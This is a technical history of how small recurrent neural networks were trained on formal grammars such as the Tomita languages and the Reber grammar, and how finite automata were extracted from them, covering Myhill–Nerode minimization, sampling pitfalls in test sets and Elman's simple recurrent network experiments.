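# Recurrent networks learning grammars and the extraction of automata from them, 1989 to 2005

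## Finite automata, recurrent networks and what it means to learn a grammar

Between 1989 and 2005, researchers trained small recurrent neural networks to separate strings that obey a formal grammar from strings that break it, then tried to extract the grammar from the trained network. A recurrent neural network is a set of simple numerical units that takes in a sequence one symbol at a time, with the units' current activations feeding into their next ones. A formal grammar is an exact rule for which strings over some alphabet are well formed. The researchers mostly chose grammars simple enough for a finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states and a fixed table of moves, to apply without error. An automaton extracted from a network was therefore an exact, testable claim about what the network had learned.

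Forcada, in *Neural Networks* (2002), traces both networks and automata to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as on-off logical units. Stephen Kleene reworked their nets in 1956 into what became the theory of finite automata, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that for every finite-state machine there is a neural net that simulates it. The two fields then had little to do with each other until the late 1980s. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag went further and proved that recurrent networks can compute whatever a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, can compute. All these results concern networks with deliberately chosen weights. Forcada's survey distinguishes what a network can compute from what it can learn to compute from examples, because architectures with a proven capacity are often hard to train.

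### Automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition table that gives exactly one next state for every state and symbol. It begins in the start state and reads a string one symbol at a time, moving to the next state given by the table. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

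Take the binary strings that never contain 000. While reading such a string from left to right, all one needs to know is how many zeros in a row have just gone by, and whether three in a row have ever occurred. That gives four states, with A as the start state:

| State | What it stands for | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no trailing zero | B | A | accept |
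| B | one trailing zero | C | A | accept |
| C | two trailing zeros | D | A | accept |
| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | reject |

The string 10010 takes the automaton through states A, B, C, A and B, and the automaton accepts it. The string 100010 takes it through A, B, C and D, and no later symbol leads out of D. Automata theorists call D a dead state, or a trap.

### When two strings lead to the same state

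No three-state table would work. Trevisan and Williams (2017), in *Notes on State Minimization*, call two strings distinguishable if some continuation, added to both, puts one result in the language and the other outside it. Otherwise the strings are equivalent. An automaton for the language must be in different states after two distinguishable strings. If it were in the same state after both, it would accept both or reject both after that continuation, and so get one wrong.

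The empty string, 0, 00 and 000 are pairwise distinguishable. The empty continuation separates 000 from the other three, because only 000 is outside the language. Appending 0 separates 00 from both the empty string and 0, because 000 is outside the language while 0 and 00 are in it. Appending 00 separates the empty string from 0, because 00 is in the language and 000 is not. Every automaton for the language therefore has at least four states.

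The converse also holds, and together the two facts make up the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Each class of equivalent strings becomes a state, and reading a symbol a leads from the class of a string x to the class of xa. This does not depend on which member of the class is chosen, because if a continuation z separated xa from ya, then az would already have separated x from y. When the number of classes is finite, the result is an automaton with one state per class, and no automaton for the language has fewer. This minimal automaton is unique up to the names of its states (Har-Peled 2020, lecture slides). When the number of classes is infinite, the language is not regular. The usual example is the language of strings made of some zeros followed by equally many ones, where 0, 00, 000 and so on are all pairwise distinguishable because each needs a different number of ones to complete it.

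A short procedure finds the minimal automaton equivalent to any given one. For example, a machine for "no 000" might have an unnecessary fifth state E, which it occupies only before the first symbol. The procedure first splits the states into accepting (E, A, B, C) and rejecting (D), then repeatedly splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol. C separates first, since 0 takes it to D, and then B, since 0 takes it to C. E and A both go to B on 0 and to A on 1, so they stay together and merge into one state. With n states, the splitting stops after at most n − 1 rounds. Automata extracted from trained networks tend to have many such duplicate states, so researchers routinely ran this procedure on them.

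### The network as a repeated map

A recurrent network also has a state and also updates it once per symbol. Its state is the state vector, the list of its hidden units' activations. In the first-order form of the update, unit i computes

s_i(t+1) = g( Σ_j V_ij s_j(t) + Σ_k W_ik I_k(t) + b_i )

Here s_j(t) is the activation of hidden unit j after t symbols, and I_k(t) is 1 if the next symbol is the k-th letter of the alphabet and 0 otherwise. V and W are tables of weights, b_i is a constant called the bias, and g is the logistic function g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (Many networks of the period instead used a second-order update, in which each weight multiplies the product of one hidden unit and one input unit.) The network accepts a string if the activation of one designated unit is above 0.5 at the end of the string.

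After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network amounts to two functions, F0 and F1, one for each symbol. Each maps one state vector to another, and in the first-order network they differ only in the constant that the input adds inside g. The network processes 10010 by applying F1, F0, F0, F1 and F0 in turn to a fixed starting state. *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (Pollack, 1991) builds on this view to define a dynamical recognizer as a space of states with a starting point, one transformation per symbol, and a decision function that labels the final point. A finite automaton fits the same description, except that its space has only finitely many points.

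A network implements a finite automaton exactly when the points that strings can reach can be divided into finitely many regions such that F0 and F1 each map every region into a single region, and the output unit stays on one side of 0.5 within each region. Whether a trained network meets this condition depends on how points move when the maps are applied repeatedly, which is the subject of dynamical systems theory.

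A single unit with no input follows x(t+1) = g(w·x(t) + b). Setting b = −w/2 makes the map symmetric around 0.5. A fixed point is a value that the map leaves unchanged, and 0.5 is a fixed point for every w.

With w = 2, the map is a contraction, meaning that each step multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some constant below 1. That constant is w/4, here a half, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4. Two copies of the unit started at 0 and 1 differ by less than a thousandth after ten steps, and both approach 0.5, as they would from any starting value. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) use the same bound for whole layers of units, and note that in a network with a single attracting point, any information from an input must die out exponentially fast.

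To recognise "no 000", a network must keep rejecting a string that contains 000, however many symbols follow. If F1 were a contraction, the state vectors after 000 followed by n ones, and after n ones alone, would approach the same point as n grows. Unless the output at that point happened to be exactly 0.5, the network would from some length on accept both strings or reject both, although only the second is in the language.

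With w = 5, the fixed point at 0.5 now repels nearby values, and two new fixed points appear, at about 0.145 and 0.855. Values near either new point move closer to it at every step, so these points are called attractors. The set of starting values that end up at an attractor is its basin. Such a unit can store one bit indefinitely. It is sensitive to initial conditions only at the boundary between the basins, where starting values of 0.49 and 0.51 end up at opposite attractors. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) uses this same map, with the weight as the adjustable quantity, to prove that a hand-programmed network can classify strings of any length correctly.

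But the stored bit is fragile at w = 5. Pascanu and his co-authors take up a 1993 example of Kenji Doya's with this weight and a varying bias, and find two attractors only while the bias lies between two critical values, which work out at about −2.66 and −2.34. An input symbol acts like a change of bias, so a symbol that shifts the bias by 0.2 from the centre of this range removes one of the attractors, and a long enough run of that symbol erases the bit. At w = 10 the range runs from about −6.8 to −3.2, more than ten times as wide, so the larger weight makes the memory more stable.

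An attractor can also be a limit cycle instead of a single point. With w = −5 and b = 2.5, the unit ends up alternating between 0.145 and 0.855, and a network that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of ones needs something similar. An attractor can also be chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow all over it and the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. The plain one-unit map with a positive weight cannot be chaotic because it preserves order, so every sequence of values rises or falls steadily to a limit. But according to *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016), a single unit that also carries over a fraction of its previous activation can pass through period doubling into chaos.

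### The learning problem

Grammatical inference is the task of finding the rule of a language from a finite list of strings, each labelled as belonging to the language or not. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrate it with eight strings to accept, among them 10010, 00 and 100100100111, and eight to reject, among them 100010, 000 and 100001. A reader soon guesses that the rule is "no three zeros in a row".

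Infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite sample, so it is easy to find a rule that fits. One such rule accepts only the eight listed strings. An automaton for it needs at least fourteen states, because it has to keep track of every position in the longest string, and it will be wrong about almost every new string. The usual remedy is to look for the smallest consistent automaton, which is the one with the fewest states that classifies the whole sample correctly.

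This problem is NP-hard, as Mark Gold and Dana Angluin proved in 1978. A method that always solved it in time polynomial in the size of the sample would also solve many well-known hard combinatorial problems in polynomial time, and hardly anyone believes that such a method exists. A 2020 proof by Zhang, which *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) presents in simplified form, uses graph colouring, the problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Every vertex and every edge becomes a letter. The empty string is an accepted example, and each single vertex letter is a rejected one. For every edge, one endpoint followed by the edge letter is accepted, and the other endpoint followed by the same letter is rejected. A consistent automaton must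 therefore be in different states after reading the two endpoints. These states act as colours, and an automaton with K + 1 states fits the sample exactly when K colours suffice for the graph.

Minimizing a known automaton is fast, as the five-state example showed. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample is harder because the sample doesn't specify how to classify the strings missing from it, and the automaton's size depends on all of those choices together. If the sample contains every string up to a given length, a polynomial-time algorithm published by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin in 1973 finds the smallest automaton. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again when even a small fraction of those strings is missing. In 1993, Pitt and Warmuth's *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time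 algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest size. Dumitru and colleagues recently showed that finding the smallest automaton stays hard even when the sample consists only of the prefixes of one binary string.

These worst-case results matter less than they may seem to for the languages in this literature. There are only about a million ways to fill in a four-state table over two symbols, so a computer can try them all for "no 000". With ten states there are around 10^23, which is too many to try. Gradient training adjusts real-valued weights until the network labels the training strings correctly, rather than searching through automata. Nothing in the procedure favours the smallest automaton, and Pollack conceded that his networks did not find it.

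Researchers who took up small grammars around 1989 mostly wanted to study what recurrent networks could learn, rather than to find a better inference algorithm. Omlin and Giles acknowledged that recurrent networks might not be the best tools for learning regular languages. The task was attractive because it requires a network to hold state information over indefinite periods but needs no feature extraction, so a failure could not be blamed on poor processing of the input. The correct answer was also known for every string, including strings far longer than any in training. Theorists were proving at the time which automata a network could represent, so it was natural to ask how many of those automata a network could learn through training.

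Pollack's larger question was how a system of simple arithmetic and slowly changing weights could come to generate language, which appears to require symbols and recursion. Linguists since Chomsky had held that regular languages cannot adequately describe the syntax of natural languages, and critics of neural networks argued that the networks could not adequately replace explicit rules. Pollack started with strings of zeros and ones. Even these were hard, because a network that had learned the rule "no 000" would have to classify infinitely many strings correctly after seeing a few dozen.

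## Choosing the languages and the example strings

In 1982 Masaru Tomita published a study of a learning method unrelated to neural networks, for which he made up seven small languages over 0 and 1. The fourth is the set of strings that do not contain 000. Neural network researchers started using all seven around 1990 because each language has a known minimal automaton that is small enough to draw and to compare with an extracted one.

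The sizes in the table come from *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). They include the dead state, which every language except 5 and 6 has. The sample strings are Tomita's.

| No. | Strings in the language | States | Accepted example | Rejected example | Accepted among the 1,024 strings of length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
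| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 1111 | 110 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 101010 | 10110 | 1 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s | 5 | 100100 | 10001 | 274 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 11100 | 11000 | 504 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 1001 | 0001 | 512 |
| 6 | the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 10111 | 1111 | 342 |
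| 7 | a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 5 | 0101 | 1010 | 176 |

Two earlier papers from the same group, *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) and *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), give the sizes as three to six states. This is probably because their strings end in a special stop symbol, which adds a state or two.

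Papers also define language 3 differently. The table follows Watrous and Kuhn's *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991), where no odd-length run of 1s may have an odd-length run of 0s anywhere after it. The papers by Wang and colleagues instead require every odd-length run of 1s to have an even-length run of 0s after it, which most readers would take to concern only the next run of 0s. The shortest string that separates the two versions is 100110. The "next run" version accepts it because 00 follows the single 1, while the "anywhere after" version rejects it because of the lone 0 at the end. Tomita's examples show that "anywhere after" is correct, since he lists 0111001101 and 11011100110 as rejected and the "next run" version would accept both. Watrous and Kuhn's count of 652 accepted strings up to length 10 also fits "anywhere after", whereas the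 other version gives 716.

Language 5 has two equivalent descriptions. One requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Pollack, like Watrous and Kuhn, instead cuts the string into pairs of symbols and requires that the pairs 01 and 10 together occur an even number of times. Each 00 or 11 adds two of the same symbol, and each mixed pair adds one 0 and one 1, so both totals are even exactly when the number of mixed pairs is even. The pairs must not overlap, because 0101 would then contain three mixed pairs and be excluded, but Tomita lists it as accepted.

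### Tomita's search and his training sets

*Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (Tomita, 1982) describes a search that starts with an automaton and keeps modifying it until it accepts all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. According to Pollack, Tomita began with a random nine-state machine and changed it by randomly adding, deleting or moving a transition, or switching a state between accepting and rejecting. He kept a change only if it improved a score.

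In the first stage the score was the number of positive examples that the machine accepted minus the number of negative examples that it accepted. With eight examples of each kind, a machine that accepts everything scores zero, a machine that rejects everything also scores zero, and a correct machine scores eight. In the second stage the search kept all the examples right while it reduced the number of states and then the number of transitions. (Watrous and Kuhn speak of at most eight states. The ninth may be the dead state, which Pollack says Tomita supplied in advance and never changed.)

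Such a search can get stuck because it never accepts a worse machine on the way to a better one, but it succeeded on these problems. The first stage took 98 changes for language 1, 442 for "no 000", 1,768 for language 5 and 2,052 for language 3. Tomita also found the smallest automaton for each language by brute-force enumeration and confirmed that the hill-climbing search could reach it.

Tomita picked the example strings by hand. Each language has only a few, from 16 for language 2 to 25 for language 3. The set for "no 000" has 20, counting the empty string, and includes seven of the 944 strings up to length 10 that contain 000.

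Pollack chose these sets because a researcher who makes up his own data can keep refining them until the network succeeds. He still had to alter the set for language 2, because his network kept accepting 110101010, which is not in the language, until he added 110 and 11010 to the rejected strings. He concluded that the difficulty lay in Tomita's "arbitrary and impoverished data sets" and not in the languages.

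The sets do have gaps. For language 1, the only rejected examples that consist of a 0 followed only by 1s are 01 and 011, and Pollack's trained network accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. But the same strings were enough for Tomita's hill-climber, which preferred machines with few states, to recover the right automata. Pollack's network had no such preference. Tomita's choices also had an advantage over a random draw. For language 1 he included 11111110 and 10111111, each one symbol away from an accepted string, and only 8 of the 256 strings of length 8 are that close.

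### How a sample of strings misleads

With more computing power, one can replace twenty chosen strings with thousands of random ones, but very few of the random strings may be in the language. Only one of the 1,024 strings of length 10 is in language 1, so a network that rejects everything scores 99.9%. The same network would score 83% on language 7 and 51% on "no 000", where 504 strings are in the language. An accuracy of 95% would therefore be a good result on "no 000" but worse than rejecting every string on language 1.

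The balance between accepted and rejected strings also changes with length. Seven of the eight strings of length 3 avoid 000, but only about 49% do at length 10, about 21% at length 20, and fewer than 2% at length 50. In a random sample of mixed lengths, most short strings are therefore accepted and most long ones rejected, so a network could do well by responding to length alone.

In their 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues tested networks and the automata extracted from them on 100,000 strings of length 200 per language, drawn to keep the true proportions of accepted and rejected strings. Only about six in a hundred million strings of that length avoid 000, so the test set for "no 000" should contain no accepted strings. The same holds for languages 1, 2, 3 and 7. A machine that always rejects would get a perfect score on these five languages. Only the tests for languages 5 and 6 can detect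 both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected strings.

One remedy is to balance the classes. Wang and colleagues (2018) did this for languages 1, 2 and 7 by repeating accepted strings during training. Repetition gives those strings more weight but adds no information, because language 1, for example, has only one string of each length and so only fourteen between lengths 1 and 14. In *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*, Bongard and Lipson (2005) object that a balanced sample may contain too little information about the many paths that lead to rejection. They add that when labels come from a real system that is slow or costly to run, balancing the classes requires many extra runs. Under their sampling method, 2.4% of strings belong to language 1, so collecting a hundred accepted strings would require labelling about 4,167. They instead keep a population of candidate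 automata and request the label of a string on which the candidates disagree most.

Balancing accepted and rejected strings also doesn't prevent the rejected ones from being too easy. Suppose the language contains only strings of 1s. A random string of length 14 contains seven 0s on average, and only 14 of the 16,383 rejected strings of that length contain exactly one. A network that wrongly ignored a single 0 would therefore misclassify less than a tenth of a percent of those rejected strings. To expose such an error, one can change one symbol in accepted strings and keep the results that fall outside the language.

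If the automaton is known, accepted strings of any length are easy to produce. Of the 504 strings of length 10 without 000, 274 begin with 1 and 230 begin with 0. Choosing 1 as the first symbol with probability 274/504, moving to the next state, and repeating the calculation for each remaining symbol gives every accepted string the same probability. The counts are quick to compute even at length 200. The score should be one that a network cannot inflate by always giving the same answer. In 2019 Wang and colleagues tested on up to 1,000 strings at each of ten lengths from 1 to 28 and reported the F1 score, which is zero for any network that never accepts a string in the language.

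The choice of strings matters for automaton-learning programs too. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Hristodorescu (2025) studied programs that turn the search for an automaton into a logic problem and slow down on large samples. To choose diverse examples, he grouped strings with similar endings and used edit distance, the fewest single-symbol changes needed to turn one string into another. These smaller samples worked better than samples drawn uniformly at random.

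### Which of the seven is hardest

If Pollack was right about the data, the languages should become about equally easy once the data are plentiful. In their 2018 paper Wang and colleagues argued that they do not, and offered a way to rank them. Place all 2^N strings of length N in random order and count how often the label changes from one string to the next. If a fraction r of the strings is in the language, the expected number of changes is close to 2r(1 − r)·2^N. The entropy of the language is the base-2 logarithm of this number divided by N, in the limit of large N:

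H = 1 + lim log₂( r(1 − r) ) / N

The paper uses an upper limit because some languages, such as number 5, accept only strings of even length. H depends on how fast the number of accepted strings grows with length N. In languages 1, 2 and 7 it grows no faster than a power of N, so H is 0. In "no 000" each extra symbol multiplies the number by about 1.839, so H is log₂ 1.839, or about 0.88. Language 3 also has an H between 0 and 1. Languages 5 and 6 accept a fixed share of all strings, at least at even lengths, so H is 1.

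Their other measure, the average edit distance, is the number of symbols one must flip to change whether a string is accepted, averaged over accepted and rejected strings. It gives the same three groups. For languages 5 and 6 the distance is 1 at every length tabulated, which suggests why these languages should be hard. Flipping any symbol of an accepted string makes it a rejected one, so a network must take every position into account. Neither language has a dead state, which would allow some strings to be rejected before their end.

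These groups apply in the limit of long strings, but networks train on short ones. At length 10, the paper's entropy values hardly separate the languages, at 0.88 for languages 3 and 6, 0.89 for "no 000", 0.90 for language 5 and 0.82 for language 7. At length 12, the value for language 3 is 0.88, which matches the "next run" definition, so the calculation used that one. The "anywhere after" definition gives 0.86. In the limit, the two definitions give 0.82 and 0.69, but both put language 3 in the middle group.

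Experiments support the top of the ranking better than the rest. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), a GRU, a later recurrent network whose learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step, reached perfect training accuracy on languages 1 to 4 and 7 but not on 5 or 6. In Wang and colleagues' 2019 experiments, GRUs with 100 hidden units still had trouble with language 6, though second-order networks with far fewer units did not. The languages still differed in difficulty when data was plentiful, which counts against Pollack's diagnosis. But *Shapley Homology* (2019) reports that three types of recurrent network (simple ones, GRUs and LSTMs) learned language 2 more slowly and less consistently than language 4, "no 000", the reverse of the order that Wang and colleagues' entropy predicts. That paper proposes a different entropy measure, which puts language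 2 above languages 1 and 4.

Tomita's search gives yet another order of difficulty. His hill-climber needed only 277 changes to learn language 6, fewer than for "no 000", whereas none of Pollack's ten training runs on language 6 succeeded. A cycle of three states is easy to build by editing a transition table but apparently hard to reach by adjusting weights a little at a time. The difficulty of a Tomita language depends on the learner and the sample.

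### Larger languages

The Tomita languages are also small enough for Tomita's exhaustive search in 1982, so success on them is weak evidence that a method would work on a machine with fifty or five hundred states.

Randomly generated automata can be any size. A common way to build one of about n states is to start with 5n/4 states, give each a random next state for 0 and for 1, and toss a coin to decide whether it accepts. The states that no string can reach are then discarded and the rest minimized. The result usually has no short description in words, so it doesn't depend on the designer's idea of a natural rule. The organisers of the Abbadingo competition of 1997 and 1998 built targets of up to 512 states in roughly this way.

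The coin tosses tend to produce languages that contain about half of all strings, which creates another problem of balance. Bongard and Lipson found that the state-merging program they tested, one of the strongest methods of its day, did well only on automata within a narrow range of balances. They proposed generating random automata with a wider range.

By 2019 Wang and colleagues had added languages over larger alphabets. One of them, over four letters, forbids certain blocks of adjacent letters, as "no 000" does. Another forbids the letters of abbaabba from occurring in that order, even with other letters in between. The automata for these two languages have seven and eight states, not counting the dead state. The group also took twenty problems with 50-symbol alphabets from STAMINA, a competition in learning automata. The contest had closed and its test labels were not available, so they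 held back a fifth of each training set for testing.

MLRegTest, which Sam van der Poel, Jeffrey Heinz and colleagues published in 2024, is a much larger collection. It contains 1,800 regular languages over alphabets of up to 64 symbols, sorted by the kind of logic needed to define them. Some of its test sets contain random strings. Others contain pairs of strings that differ by one edit, where only one string of each pair belongs to the language. Separate sets hold strings longer than those used in training. In 2025 Alexandra Butoi and colleagues released FLaRe, a set of tests in which a network must decide whether strings belong to a given language, which may be regular or more complex. It includes an efficient way to sample strings of a chosen length.

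### The Reber grammar

All of these tests need rejected strings, and someone has to decide where those come from. The other standard test of the early period avoided the question. The psychologist Arthur Reber had devised a small grammar in the 1960s to study how people pick up rules without noticing them, and Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and James McClelland trained recurrent networks on it in 1989. Every string begins with B and ends with E. In between, one moves through a diagram that offers two choices at each point:

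| Position | One choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (after B) | T, go to 1 | P, go to 2 |
| 1 | S, stay at 1 | X, go to 3 |
| 2 | T, stay at 2 | V, go to 4 |
| 3 | X, go to 2 | S, go to 5 |
| 4 | P, go to 3 | V, go to 5 |
| 5 | E, and stop | |

BTXSE and BPVVE are the shortest strings, and BTSSXXTVVE is a longer one. Each of the letters T, P, S, X and V occurs twice in the diagram and leads to a different position each time, so the position cannot be determined from the latest of these letters alone. The minimal automaton has nine states, including the dead state.

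Random strings over these seven letters are nearly useless as negative examples, because only 2 of the 16,807 strings of length 5 are grammatical. Grammatical strings, however, are easy to generate by tossing a coin at each choice, and they average eight letters. The researchers could then train a network to predict the next letter at every step, which required no negative examples.

The embedded Reber grammar makes the task harder. A string begins with B, continues with T or P, then contains a complete Reber string, then repeats the same T or P, and ends with E, so BTBTXSETE is grammatical and BTBTXSEPE is not. The minimal automaton needs two copies of the inner diagram, one for each second letter, which increases its size from 9 states to 21. A network has to retain the second letter through an inner string of any length, although nothing in the inner string depends on it.

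## Training a network to predict the next symbol

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, designed the network that Cleeremans and his colleagues trained on the Reber grammar, and had circulated the design in a 1988 technical report. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) objected to the usual practice of spreading a whole sequence over one long row of input units. The length of the row limits the length of the sequence. It also turns 011100000 and 000111000 into very different inputs, although the second is only the first shifted by two places. Elman's simple recurrent network (SRN) reads one symbol at a time, along with a copy of its own previous state.

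### The copied layer and the one-step gradient

An SRN has input units for the current symbol, hidden units, output units, and one context unit for each hidden unit. Every context unit starts at 0.5. At each symbol the hidden units compute their activations from the input and context units, and the output units compute theirs from the hidden units. The hidden activations then overwrite the context units, ready for the next symbol. The hidden units thus follow the first-order update described earlier, with the context units supplying the previous state vector. What distinguished Elman's network was how cheaply he trained it. Back-propagation, the standard training method, works out how a small change in each weight would change the output error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Elman applied it after every symbol and treated the context units as ordinary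 fixed inputs. But the context also depends on the weights. For a single hidden unit with input x(t) and activation h(t), the update is h(t) = g(w x(t) + v h(t−1)), and its full derivative with respect to v is

dh(t)/dv = g′ · ( h(t−1) + v · dh(t−1)/dv )

Elman's procedure keeps the first term in the brackets and drops the second, which measures how v has affected the current state through earlier states. The computer therefore needs no record of earlier steps. However, an error at the tenth symbol can change how the network uses whatever remains in its context units, but cannot change how it stored the second symbol.

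### Why prediction needs no negative examples

Elman trained his networks to predict the next symbol, and the string itself supplies the correct answer one step later.

The next symbol is often uncertain, and the network then learns probabilities. Suppose a letter comes next with probability p and its output unit has activation a. The expected squared error is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a², which equals (a − p)² + p(1 − p). As Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) explain in *Graded State Machines*, this error is smallest when a = p. A letter that never occurs in some context should end up with an activation near zero there, so its absence serves as negative evidence.

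Suppose a fair coin chooses each symbol of a string, except that a 1 always follows 00, so 000 never occurs. The best prediction is an even chance of 0 or 1 in states A and B, and a certain 1 in state C. A network that predicts this has learned the rule from valid strings alone. It must distinguish A from B even though they require the same prediction, because a 0 leads from A to B but from B to C. The prediction error at A and B does not help the network separate them. In this language the latest symbol distinguishes them, since it is 0 in B and never in A, but in many grammars it does not distinguish such states.

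### Bits, letters and words

Elman's first experiment used a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the previous two (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). The other bits were random, and nothing marked where a group of three began. After 600 passes through the stream, a network with two hidden units had lower error at every third bit. Its outputs showed that it was applying the exclusive-or rule at every position and predicted the random bits correctly only by chance.

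A second stream mixed the syllables ba, dii and guuu in random order. A network with 20 hidden units learned to predict the vowels but not which consonant would follow them. It did predict when a consonant was due, which required keeping track of how many vowels had gone by. In a third experiment Elman ran 200 sentences together into 4,963 letters without spaces. The prediction error was high at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on, so the peaks roughly marked the word boundaries.

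The fourth experiment introduced a way of looking inside the network. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from 29 words and a set of templates, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked cat and mouse as similar. He trained a network with 150 hidden units on six passes through the text. Its outputs came close to the true probabilities of the possible next words. The mean cosine between the two vectors was 0.916, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

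He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more, recorded the state vector after every word, and averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words. Hierarchical clustering joins the closest vectors, then the closest groups, until all of them form one tree. The tree separated nouns from verbs. It divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could create such a tree. Words of the same class occur in similar contexts, so their averaged vectors would resemble each other even without learning. Elman therefore clustered all of the more than 27,000 individual vectors and reported the same tree, with no instance of a word in another word's branch. This partly answers the objection, but he did not run an untrained network for comparison. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential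 Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, clustered state vectors before any training and found them already grouped by the current letter and subdivided by the letters before it.

Elman also replaced the word "man" with a new word, "zog", whose input unit had always been off during training. Zog's averaged vector took the place of man's in the tree. Training had never changed the weights from that input unit, so zog's position must have come from the context units.

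### The Reber grammar with three hidden units

Nobody had drawn up a minimal automaton for Elman's sentences that could be compared with the tree. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, used the Reber grammar, whose minimal automaton is easy to write down. They trained an SRN with only three hidden units on 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters, generated by choosing between the grammar's branches with equal probability.

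To judge whether a string was grammatical from the network's predictions, they counted a letter as legal if its output unit's activation was above 0.3, and accepted the string if every letter up to the final E was legal at its position. The ideal activation of a legal letter is usually 0.5, but the training settings sometimes left it as low as 0.3. The network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings. It also correctly classified 70,000 random strings, 0.3% of which were grammatical.

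The result on random strings is weaker evidence than it looks. At most points two of the six possible symbols are legal, so each symbol in a random string has about one chance in three of being legal, and only about 1% of strings are still grammatical after four symbols. Nearly all of the 70,000 strings therefore tested only the first few predictions. A third, harder test used grammatical strings of more than 100 letters, and the network predicted all the legal letters at every step and no others.

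Clustering the state vectors gave one group for each position in the grammar's diagram, regardless of which letter had led there. Each group was subdivided by route. For example, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS all reach the last position, but their vectors formed separate subgroups. The researchers called the SRN a graded state machine because its states, unlike those of a finite automaton, kept a trace of the route.

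The match between clusters and positions depended on the network being small. A network with 15 hidden units reached the same standard after only 20,000 strings, but it split positions 1, 2 and 3 into several clusters according to the letter that had led there. Networks with three hidden units sometimes failed. Positions 1 and 3 both allow X or S next, and some of these networks gave them almost identical state vectors, so they could not distinguish the first X of a string from the second. This is the same problem as with states A and B, in a grammar where the latest letter doesn't always help to distinguish the positions.

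In their conference paper, Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors follow the clusters through training on a reduced, 12-string version of the grammar. After 100 passes the network almost ignored its context and gave nearly the same output after both occurrences of S in the diagram, with activations of about 0.36 for S, 0.33 for X, 0.16 for V and 0.17 for E. The weights from the letters to the hidden units were still changing, so the context had no stable meaning and adjustments to the context weights cancelled out. Once each letter produced a steady pattern, the context reliably indicated the previous letter, and by about pass 700 the network could distinguish the two occurrences of S.

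In one experiment, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of the 43 grammatical strings that have at most eight letters. After TSSXXV the next letter can be P or V, but after TSSSXXV it must be V, because a string that continued with P would exceed eight letters. The network gave P an activation of 0.54 after TSSXXV and 0.02 after TSSSXXV, so it had retained the effect of one extra S from several letters earlier. On the other 22 strings, it predicted a wrong letter in 10 of 165 cases and missed a legal one in another 10.

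### Losing the first letter

In that experiment the whole path mattered because every S used up part of the permitted length, and this helped the network. The embedded Reber grammar gives no such help, since the first letter determines the last and nothing in between depends on it. In the group's version, which drops the inner B and E, a string consists of T or P, an inner string, and the same T or P again. Cleeremans and his co-authors trained a network with 15 hidden units on 2.4 million letters from this grammar. At the end of a string it still predicted T and P about equally, whatever the first letter had been.

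The researchers explained the failure with the strings PSSSP and TSSST. To predict the last letter, the network must have a different state vector after the third S in each string, so the vectors must also differ after every earlier S. An untrained network preserves some difference, because its context differs after the first letter. But repeating the same input drives a network towards a single state. Starting from random weights, networks with 3 hidden units settled into such a state after about three repetitions on average, and networks with 15 after about eight.

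Training can make this worse. The two strings require the same predictions until the last letter, and similar outputs tend to go with similar state vectors, so each adjustment during the run of S's makes the two sets of vectors more alike. The total error sometimes fell early and then rose sharply, because the network improved its predictions of the shared letters by erasing the difference it needed to predict the last one. The one-step gradient cannot correct this, since the error at the last letter is not propagated back to the steps where the difference disappeared.

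A network with 15 hidden units learned these two strings after about 10,000 passes. Extra units helped, but training time still grew exponentially as the number of letters in the middle rose from 2 to 12, at every network size from 7 to 120 units.

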